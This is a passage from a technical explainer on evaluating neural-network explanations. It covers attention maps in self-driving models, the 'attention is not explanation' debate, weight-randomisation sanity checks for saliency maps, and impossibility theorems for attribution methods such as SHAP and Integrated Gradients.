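As printed, the penalty can't do this. Each frame's weights sum to 1 and the training sequences are 20 frames long, so the weights always add up to 20 and the penalty is always 200 − 20 = 180. A constant has no gradient, and λ would have no effect. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), the image-captioning paper from which Kim and Canny took the idea, squares the bracket. If sᵢ is the total weight that location i receives over the sequence, the squared penalty is

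Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)² = 160 + Σᵢ sᵢ²

This comes to 162 when attention is perfectly even and 560 when it stays on one location throughout, so it favours wide maps. Kim and Canny got wide maps, so the missing square is probably a misprint.

They trained networks with λ at 0, 10 and 20. In a 35-second stretch of video from the driving company Comma.ai, the highlighted area grows visibly wider as λ increases. The maps highlight lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead. The table gives the average steering error in degrees on test recordings from three datasets. HCE is a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley.

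| Network | Comma.ai | HCE | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention, no LSTM | 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.12 |
| LSTM without attention | 2.58 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| Attention, λ = 0 | 2.52 | 1.18 | 4.15 |
| Attention, λ = 10 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 4.17 |
| Attention, λ = 20 | 2.44 | 1.20 | 4.19 |

On Comma.ai, the three attention networks differ in average steering error by at most 0.12 degrees, while the errors within each test have a standard deviation of more than 3 degrees. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one map to another, and whoever sets λ chooses the map. This is the paper's clearest sign that a training objective can shape an explanation.

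Changing λ gives a new network, unlike changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients, which only changes the explanation of the same network. If there are several equally good ways to steer, each of the three maps could be faithful to its own network. But all three networks might instead steer by the same lane lines, with the later layers ignoring most of what the wider maps let through. The maps would look the same in either case, so finding out which is true takes an intervention.

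### Blacking out the highlighted regions

Kim and Canny's intervention is a filter that runs after the network has produced its map:

1. Enlarge the 10-by-20 map to the size of the image and blur it.
2. Scatter 500 points at random, more densely where the map is brighter, over a run of consecutive frames.
3. Group points that lie close together into clusters, and ignore stragglers.
4. Draw the tightest convex outline around each cluster in each frame.
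5. Set every pixel inside one outline to zero, run the network again and measure how much worse its prediction becomes.
6. Keep the regions whose removal worsens the prediction, and delete the rest from the map.

The filter discarded 62 per cent of the attended regions on Comma.ai and 58 per cent on HCE as spurious. These figures fit poorly with Kim and Canny's conclusion that attention maps are suitable explanations of what a steering network does, because most of the regions a passenger would see on the unfiltered map failed their own causal test.

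The exact percentages are less trustworthy, because the paper doesn't state how much worse the prediction has to become for a region to count as causal, and a stricter threshold would discard more regions. The filter also measures error against the human driver's steering rather than a region's influence on the network. Suppose the driver steered 5 degrees and the network steers 8 because of a shadow. If blacking out the shadow changes the network's output to 5, the error drops to zero, so the filter would discard the region that explains the mistake.

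No training image had a black polygon lying across the road, and NVIDIA's trouble with warped poles showed that a steering network can readily respond to image artifacts. The network might respond to the polygon as it would to a dark vehicle. The error would then rise no matter what the polygon covered, and the filter would keep a region that had no influence of its own.

Removing one region at a time can make the filter delete regions the network uses when two of them carry the same information, like the lane line and the kerb in the first section's example. If either lane marking is enough to steer by, the filter would delete both, and the refined map would show neither. Removing regions in pairs would catch this case, but it needs more runs of the network. Kim and Canny's illustration has eight clusters, which make 28 pairs and 255 combinations of any size, each needing its own run.

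So the true share of irrelevant regions could be higher or lower than 62 per cent. The filter also tests only regions that the attention map highlighted, so it can't reveal an influence that the map missed.

In the published version of the paper, Kim and Canny consider zeroing the features at the attended locations instead of the pixels. This would be faster, because the convolutional layers would not have to run again, and it would leave no polygon in the image. But they point out that the feature grid is too coarse to separate one car or lane marking from the next. Neighbouring locations also draw on overlapping patches of the image, so zeroing one would leave much of the same information in the others.

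### Changing the network to get a sparser map

Kim later tried a different way to make attention maps less crowded, working with Bansal at Waymo (*Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal, 2020). They used ChauffeurNet, a driving model that takes overhead drawings of the scene instead of camera images. Separate drawings show the lanes, speed limits, intended route, traffic lights and surrounding road users, and the model predicts the car's next ten positions. When they added ordinary attention, the maps were "vague and verbose", highlighting nearly everything that might matter, and the predictions became less accurate.

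They responded by having the network sum the weighted features from all locations into one short list of numbers. The list can't hold the whole scene, so training favours attention to the parts that matter most. Lane geometry and other dense information were hard to compress, so they gave the network a second branch that receives them directly. The new maps were much sparser, often marking just a stop sign or a few cars, and the predictions were slightly more accurate than those of the original ChauffeurNet.

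Kim and Bansal measure sparsity by entropy:

S(α) = −Σᵢ αᵢ log αᵢ

The attention maps have 50 by 50 locations. Entropy is 0 if all the weight falls on one location and about 7.8, the natural logarithm of 2,500, if the weight is spread evenly. One version of the design attached each location's coordinates to its features, which made the maps sparser but the predictions slightly less accurate. Here too, someone had to choose how much accuracy to give up for sparser maps.

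Low entropy means that the map is concentrated in a few places, but it doesn't show whether the network's output depends on them. The map is sparse partly because the second branch carries the lane geometry around the attention weights, so a lane can be dark on the map and still determine the path. Kim and Bansal had raised the same worry about an earlier model that fed the whole scene to the network alongside the attended part. Their own map is a better guide to other road users, because information about them has to pass through the narrow attention channel.

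Kim and Bansal also altered some scenes. When they deleted the vehicles ahead, the attention moved to a stop sign, and when they changed the red lights, it moved to the vehicles ahead. This shows that the map responds sensibly to the scene. A test of faithfulness would delete what the map highlights, delete something else, and compare the changes in the planned path. In other examples, the map left out the oncoming lanes at an intersection. Kim and Bansal acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network overlooked those lanes or used them without the map showing it.

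In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested sparsity more directly. They trained networks to classify text, using a setting that controls how sparse the attention is. They then compared the attention on each word with two other measures of the word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is deleted. On film reviews, sparser attention agreed less with both measures. They suggest that the network spreads its information differently when attention is sparse. Attention in these networks falls on internal representations, each of which already mixes information from many words, so focusing on a few representations doesn't single out a few words. They don't treat the other measures as the truth, and they cite one study in which sparsity did help.

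More recent work makes attention sparse in transformers, the design behind current language models, in which attention carries information between positions in every layer. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. Attention is scattered everywhere in the ordinary one, while in the sparse one the first layer connects the digits to be added and the next brings in the carry only when there is one. Restricting the flow of information in this way may avoid the mixing that Meister and colleagues describe. However, the attention map for addition can be compared with a known procedure, and driving has no such procedure. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists the need to fine-tune an already trained language model as the method's main drawback. As with λ, the readable attention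 then belongs to the altered model rather than the original.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Meister and colleagues extended a test from a dispute that began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights show why a text classifier made its prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They found little support for either in recurrent networks. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because recurrent networks mix information from different words before applying attention.

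They then changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They found stronger examples by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one hostile film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. Someone shown only the second heatmap would explain that prediction quite differently.

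Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that nobody had shown a network that would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights directly, separately for each text, whereas a network computes its attention with parts trained together with the rest of the network. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible from the original's. The new networks made similar predictions with different attention, although the attention could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

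They also fixed attention so that every word had equal weight. On one set of news articles, the classifier's score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then tested different sets of weights in a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the network trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter that the substitutes lacked.

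The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and agree that alternative attention weights should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction. But they object to treating all attention as meaningless, since a heatmap can be a useful and plausible rationale without being the only one. Jain and Wallace concede that a prediction may have several valid explanations and that gradients are not ground truth either.

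One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler checks is whether a model needs its attention. The steering network hardly needed it on Comma.ai and Udacity, where the LSTM without attention steered about as well as the versions with it. On HCE, attention reduced the error from 1.57 degrees to between 1.18 and 1.25. For their other simpler check, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same text classifier from different random starting points, and its attention changed considerably on some data. Kim and Canny report no such repeats, so some of the difference between their three maps may be due to chance, though chance would not be expected to widen the maps as λ increases.

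*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention instead of saliency methods, which are designed to provide them. In a car, one reason is speed, because the attention weights are available as soon as the steering output is. Saliency methods also disagree with one another, so anyone who switches to them still needs to test the maps by changing the input.

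### How recent driving models check their maps

In most recent work, researchers still check their maps against people's expectations. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a term to the training loss that encourages a driving model's feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. Like λ, this term changes the network to produce better maps. It also raised the driving score on one set of simulated routes from 53 to 62 out of 100.

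Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared the maps with boxes drawn around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one simulated town, the share of the boxed area that the maps covered rose from 9 to 30 per cent after the causal test. But only about 2 per cent of the highlighted area lay inside the boxes, both before and after the test. The boxes also mark what a driver ought to notice, which may not be what the network uses.

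Their other test correlates the total amount of highlighting with the steering. For one of the model's two steering signals, the correlation was +0.12, compared with −0.22 for the original model. They take the positive sign as evidence that the new maps follow what matters for driving, but the original model's correlation is stronger, and a correlation of 0.12 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in steering.

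*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses attention inside the model but displays maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based saliency method, instead of the attention itself. The Grad-CAM target is an equal mixture of the scores for the driving decision and for the model's stated reasons, so a bright region may have affected the reasons and not the decision. The paper scores the reasons by their agreement with human labels, which again measures plausibility.

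Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran an intervention on a much larger scale than Kim and Canny's. They studied PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans from a list of nearby objects instead of an image. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they deleted each object in turn and recorded how the planned speed and path changed. Deleting an object from the list leaves an ordinary road scene, with no blacked-out patch. They counted an object as relevant if its removal changed the speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They set these thresholds high because just reordering the list can change the plan by nearly that much.

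They compared the relevant objects with those that stood out in the attention weights, which they combined in three ways. Using the weights from the last layer alone, a common choice, did worst. Adding up the weights from all layers, as PlanT's developers had done, found 98 per cent of the relevant objects on straight single-lane roads, where there was never more than one. In scenes with two relevant objects, it found just under half. It also often picked irrelevant objects. Even at a strict setting, when it picked one object on a straight single-lane road, that object was relevant only 28 per cent of the time.

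Lusvarghi and Gozalvez think the pattern comes from training. PlanT learned from a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the vehicle directly ahead, and attention tends to fall on that vehicle whether or not it currently affects the plan.

Some of the apparent false alarms may come from the test. If two pedestrians cross together and either one is deleted, the car still stops for the other, so the test counts both as irrelevant. An object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second also falls below the threshold. The missed objects are harder to attribute to the test, because deleting any one of them changed the plan by more than the threshold. At one intersection, the attention map highlighted the car ahead, which was already leaving, but not the one crossing the vehicle's path.

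## Testing saliency maps by scrambling the network

Deleting objects from a driving scene tests an attention map by changing the input. Another test keeps the input the same and replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. If a saliency map shows what the network has learned, it should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on the most widely used saliency methods, and several of the maps hardly changed.

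One network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The researchers made a saliency map for it with a method called Guided Backpropagation, re-initialised every weight at random, and made the map again. The two maps were "virtually indistinguishable", so a radiologist who found the first convincing would have found the second just as convincing.

### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

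Some of the methods they tested appeared in the first section: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The rest build on the gradient in other ways.

Ordinary backpropagation stops the gradient signal at any ReLU that was inactive. Guided Backpropagation follows the same rule but also stops the signal wherever it is negative, so a signal of −2 that reaches an active neuron becomes 0 instead of passing through unchanged. This makes the maps look cleaner, but they are no longer gradients of the network's output.

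Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight αₖ, which is the gradient of the class score S with respect to that map, averaged over all positions:

αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

In the earlier PilotNet example, VisualBackProp would highlight a tree that the later layers ignored. Grad-CAM would give the feature map that responds to the tree a weight of 0, so only the lane line would show. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has low resolution. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map.

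### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the parameter randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and re-initialised it cumulatively from the output layer down. They computed a new map at each of 17 stages, until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

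The label randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them until it gets more than 95 per cent of the training images right. Since the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a method's maps for this network look like its maps for a network trained on the true labels, the method can't be showing how images relate to labels. Chen and colleagues' check of VisualBackProp with random steering angles was a small version of the same test.

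Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps using the rank correlation of the pixels' attributions, once with the signs kept and once with absolute values. They also used structural similarity, a standard measure that compares two images patch by patch. To calibrate these measures, they compared real maps with pure noise and got scores very close to 0 on every measure.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, so both methods were counted as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same at every stage of weight randomisation, on every network and dataset. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation map changed but still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

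Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 it would have failed if structural similarity had been the only measure. After scrambling, Grad-CAM's map and those of the two methods that failed had among the highest structural similarity to their original maps of all the methods.

### A bird that survives

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when it was computed on absolute values. But with the signs kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

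A four-pixel image shows how this can happen. Let the pixels have brightness 1, 2, 5 and 9, and suppose that the trained network's gradient is (1, 1, −1, 1) and the scrambled network's is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Gradient times input gives

trained: (1, 2, −5, 9)

scrambled: (−1, −2, 5, 9)

Three of the four signs have flipped, and the rank correlation is only 0.2. If we take absolute values, both maps become (1, 2, 5, 9), an exact copy of the image, and the correlation rises to 1.

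Real gradients also vary in size, but the image's outline is still visible when the gradient is multiplied by the image. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying photographs by random vectors instead of a network's gradients. The products still resembled one another.

In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which preceded the full study, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random networks give much the same explanations as trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in a note on that paper, blamed the result for Integrated Gradients on comparing only absolute values, which ignores signs, and on including the black background of the handwritten digits. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly 0 whatever the network's weights, and nearly 80 per cent of the pixels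 in a typical digit image are black. Even two unrelated random vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in both.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after they randomized the output layer. This is close to the 0.42 they measured when they multiplied the same digit by two unrelated random vectors. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. They add that these results show only that the workshop paper had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy.

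The full study reports results for both signed and absolute values. The signed values pass the test, but a map of their absolute values, which is what most people would draw, fails. An engineer looking at that map can't tell a trained network from a scrambled one, because dropping the sign removes the information that distinguishes them.

Multiplying by the input is also optional. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran Integrated Gradients with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Without it, the structural similarity between the maps from the trained and the scrambled Inception network was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third stage of scrambling. They recommend that users compare both versions, though the attributions lose completeness without the factor.

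On text, the factor made little difference. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the attributions over the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values mostly cancelled, so the scores changed both with and without the factor when the model's weights were randomized.

### Why untrained networks draw outlines

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its images looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially Guided Backpropagation's. The edge detector's images also tended to mark the parts of an object that a person would call important, so viewers who expect an explanation can easily mistake the edges for one.

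Multiplying by the input explains some of the outlines, but a plain gradient can produce them too. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a final sum. In a one-dimensional example, a row of pixels has brightness 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, and an untrained filter doubles each pixel and subtracts the next one. The filter's responses are 2, 2, −2, 6 and 6, and the ReLU turns the −2 into 0.

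Away from the ends of the row, each pixel affects two neurons, one with a weight of 2 and one with a weight of −1. In the flat stretches both neurons are active, so the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1. The neuron connected to both pixels beside the edge is inactive, so each pixel loses one term. Their gradients are −1 and 2, which makes the edge stand out even though the filter is untrained.

In deeper networks, the plain gradient looks more like noise, which hides such outlines. Guided Backpropagation removes much of that noise. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that, under certain conditions, Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, a finding that fits the X-ray result well.

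### Does the task decide the result?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the original tasks may have been a bad choice. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can therefore be alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the weights. They suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where photographs often have a single object in the middle.

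They put the objection in the language of causal inference. The task affects the map in two ways, through the network trained on it and through the images that come with it, so comparing maps on one task can't isolate the effect of the network. Their remedy is to average over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like x comes from task t. The original experiments are the case where all the tasks are natural.

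Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were damaged. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. They also pasted together pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups of classes. On these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps of trained and random networks clearly differed. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map marked the espresso, while the random network's map marked both. Plain gradient maps distinguished trained from random networks equally well.

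This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation's maps depend partly on the weights a network has learned, since the espresso would not have stood out otherwise. But the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, the kind of judgement the original study warned about. The result also doesn't help someone who wants to debug an ordinary image classifier or the X-ray network, because on those tasks a broken network still produces much the same map as a working one.

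Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between the two methods, because both pass when it is done properly.

### What top-down scrambling leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on tests that scramble the network. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that each method scored highest and measured how far the output fell, those methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Blurring tests also depend on assumptions, so the conflict doesn't show which test is wrong.

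Part of the trouble is the similarity measure. One factor in structural similarity is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance near 0, so the whole factor is near 0. The test counts low similarity as a good result, and noise therefore does very well. A "method" that ignored the network and drew fresh static each time would get a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

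Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so the grass should stay dark in the map. When they randomised the VGG-16 network from its twelfth layer upwards, features such as the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant in LRP's maps.

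Strong activations tend to keep their influence even when the weights are randomised. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed a neuron with random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula that gives the weaker group about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing the stronger one. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map would not be expected to change much.

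These arguments explain much of the similarity at the early stages of scrambling. They explain less about the X-ray, where every layer was random, so no learned features remained. Binder and colleagues accept that scrambling a network should affect its explanations. But they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change, and want the test used only to show whether the maps change at all.

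Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It also scrambles the network from the bottom up, so that no learned features remain below the random layers. Another version measures the entropy of each map's values before and after full randomisation, rather than comparing the maps themselves. It assumes that a random network should give a more disordered map.

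With the entropy version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. All ten methods changed to some degree, so they would all pass a yes-or-no test, including the one that failed in 2018. Hedström and colleagues also included random attributions as a control, which should rank last. These usually scored poorly, but in some settings they scored slightly above Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. This makes the ranking hard to trust, although the repaired test is more stable than the original in most of their comparisons.

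### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around things such as pedestrians and cars and gives each box a class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scrambled three detectors and explained both the class scores and the box coordinates. They used Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad.

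The scores depended more on the object detector than on the saliency method. The researchers scored the maps by eye on six features, such as whether the random network's map looked like an edge detector's or had changed in texture. All four methods scored 7 on the newest detector, EfficientDet-D0, and 5 on an older one, SSD. On the third, Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and Guided Backpropagation only 1.

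Some of this comes from the design of the networks. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and becomes the plain gradient. Scrambling Faster R-CNN produced checkerboard patterns in the Guided Backpropagation maps, which raised the structural similarity even though the patterns had moved.

The verdicts are less firm than the scores suggest. Padmanabhan and colleagues write in one place that Faster R-CNN fails the test, and in another that all the methods pass it for all the detectors because the maps did change. The scores also come from only 15 images. For the label test, they trained a detector on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and distorted boxes, and no method failed.

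### How researchers use the test now

The test is still standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. Researchers often run it on new methods, but they have responded to the objections in different ways. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of its network and treats the result as one diagnostic among several. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' findings and reports how similar the maps are after full randomisation. However, one of its two remaining measures is the rank correlation of absolute values, which made Integrated Gradients look unchanged in 2018.

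The order of scrambling can still change the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that highlights what makes a network treat two inputs, such as photographs of a bee and a fly, as similar or different. When layers were scrambled cumulatively from the top or from the bottom, the correlation with the original map never rose above 0.30. When only one layer was scrambled, the correlation was about 0.1 for three of the layers but 0.92 for another. Reporting only the 0.92 would make the method appear to fail the test.

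Some saliency maps look like the output of an edge detector but still depend on the network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that produces such maps. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the regions it selected for the trained network and for a fully random one overlapped by only 0.04, where 1 would mean identical regions. So the resemblance to edges, which had counted against Guided Backpropagation, isn't enough to show that a map is independent of the network. That requires the scrambling test.

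In other cases the method was almost certain to pass the test. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains an image classifier by splitting a class score into contributions from parts of the image and pairs of parts, which add up almost exactly to the score. Randomising the stored prototypes that define the classes lowered the rank correlation from 1 to 0 and the accuracy on bird species from 92 to 1.5 per cent. Since the contributions are pieces of the score, they could hardly have stayed the same when the score changed so much.

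*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea beyond saliency maps. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The paper lists similar findings for random neural networks, including small classifiers that appear to read meaningful information from the networks' activations. It recommends comparing a trained network with many scrambled ones, as in a significance test. If the trained network's result beats those of 20 scrambled networks, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper calls this a low bar because several incompatible explanations can pass the test.

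### What a pass and a failure establish

Any saliency method that passes the weight test would still pass if it shifted all its maps 50 pixels to the left. The original and scrambled maps would differ from each other as much as before, even though the shifted maps would highlight the wrong part of every image. Passing therefore shows that the maps depend on the network's weights in some way, but not that they depend on them in the right way. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient for the same reason.

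Researchers can also change a method until it passes the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this with gradient times input. Its version uses the gradients of every class score instead of only the chosen one, and sets the pixels it treats as irrelevant to zero. The paper suggests that these changes may also improve the maps, but passing the test can't show that on its own.

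Failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided the details of the test are reported. A failure shows that, for a particular task, display and set of scrambled layers, the map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing in those layers. The map therefore can't be used to find faults in them. The same method might still work on another task, and if the map showed only the size of each value, the values might still be useful with their signs included.

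## A proof that attribution scores can fail to answer the user's question

Integrated Gradients passes the scrambling test as long as its attributions keep their signs, so those attributions depend on what a network has learned. But people often use them to answer a more specific question, such as whether the output would go up if a feature went up. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a family of methods, including Integrated Gradients, can't be guaranteed to answer that question better than guessing. The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

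Questions of this kind come up when someone wants to act on an explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, a problem researchers call recourse. A developer wants to know whether a network is reacting to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

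### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties. One is completeness, familiar from Integrated Gradients: the attributions add up to the change in the output from the baseline to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also allow the baseline to be a whole collection of inputs, such as the training data, in which case the comparison is with the average output:

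Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline)

Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature j. The other property, linearity, applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Linearity requires each feature to get the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Both properties seem like basic requirements. Completeness prevents a method from omitting part of the output or counting it twice, and linearity prevents it from crediting a feature for a term the feature doesn't appear in. Suppose a loan model adds separate points for income and debt, and an applicant scores 3 points above the baseline for income and 1 point below it for debt. The only attributions with both properties are 3 for income and −1 for debt, which most people would want. The plain gradient isn't complete. On the road with both markings in view, it was (0,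 0), although the output was 1 higher than on an empty road.

### SHAP

The best-known method with both properties, besides Integrated Gradients, is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others take values from the baseline. The attribution of feature j is

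φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × (v(S with j) − v(S))

where p is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The fraction turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which the features could switch, one by one, from their baseline values to their actual ones.

For the road with both markings, with the empty road as the baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each marking 0.5. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), SHAP splits the credit equally, whereas Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x₁. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity, so we can't use those properties to choose between their answers.

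A model with p features has 2ᵖ sets of features, so for more than a few features the software has to estimate SHAP values from a sample of those sets. KernelSHAP, a common version, does this by fitting a weighted linear model. For photographs, the usual software blocks out groups of pixels.

### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the output at the baseline, whatever the model does in between. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, gives both an attribution of 1. For Model B, Integrated Gradients gets 1 by averaging a slope of 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second.

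If each model stays linear over this range, increasing x from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.8. Two more piecewise linear models show other ways attribution scores can fail.

| Model | Output at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −2 |

Model C has a positive attribution but doesn't react to small changes at all. Model D reacts to small changes as strongly as B, but has an attribution of 0, which the cancer researchers would have read as "no effect".

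Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as x increases. Any decision rule gives some probability q of answering "falls" when the attribution is 1. This probability is the same for A and B because both have attribution 1. The user is right about A with probability 1 − q and about B with probability q, so their average accuracy over the two is 1/2, the same as from tossing a coin.

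Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in one way near the input, such as rising, and the alternative is that it behaves in another, such as falling. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all the models that fit the description. The theorem is that

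specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every complete and linear method and every rule based on its attributions. A rule that ignores the attributions and rejects at random with a fixed probability scores exactly 1.

The proof needs a pair like A and B for any two behaviours a user might want to distinguish. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution. Further from the input, the model is a straight line, which they tilt until the average output over the baseline has the value that completeness requires. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

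### What the theorem assumes

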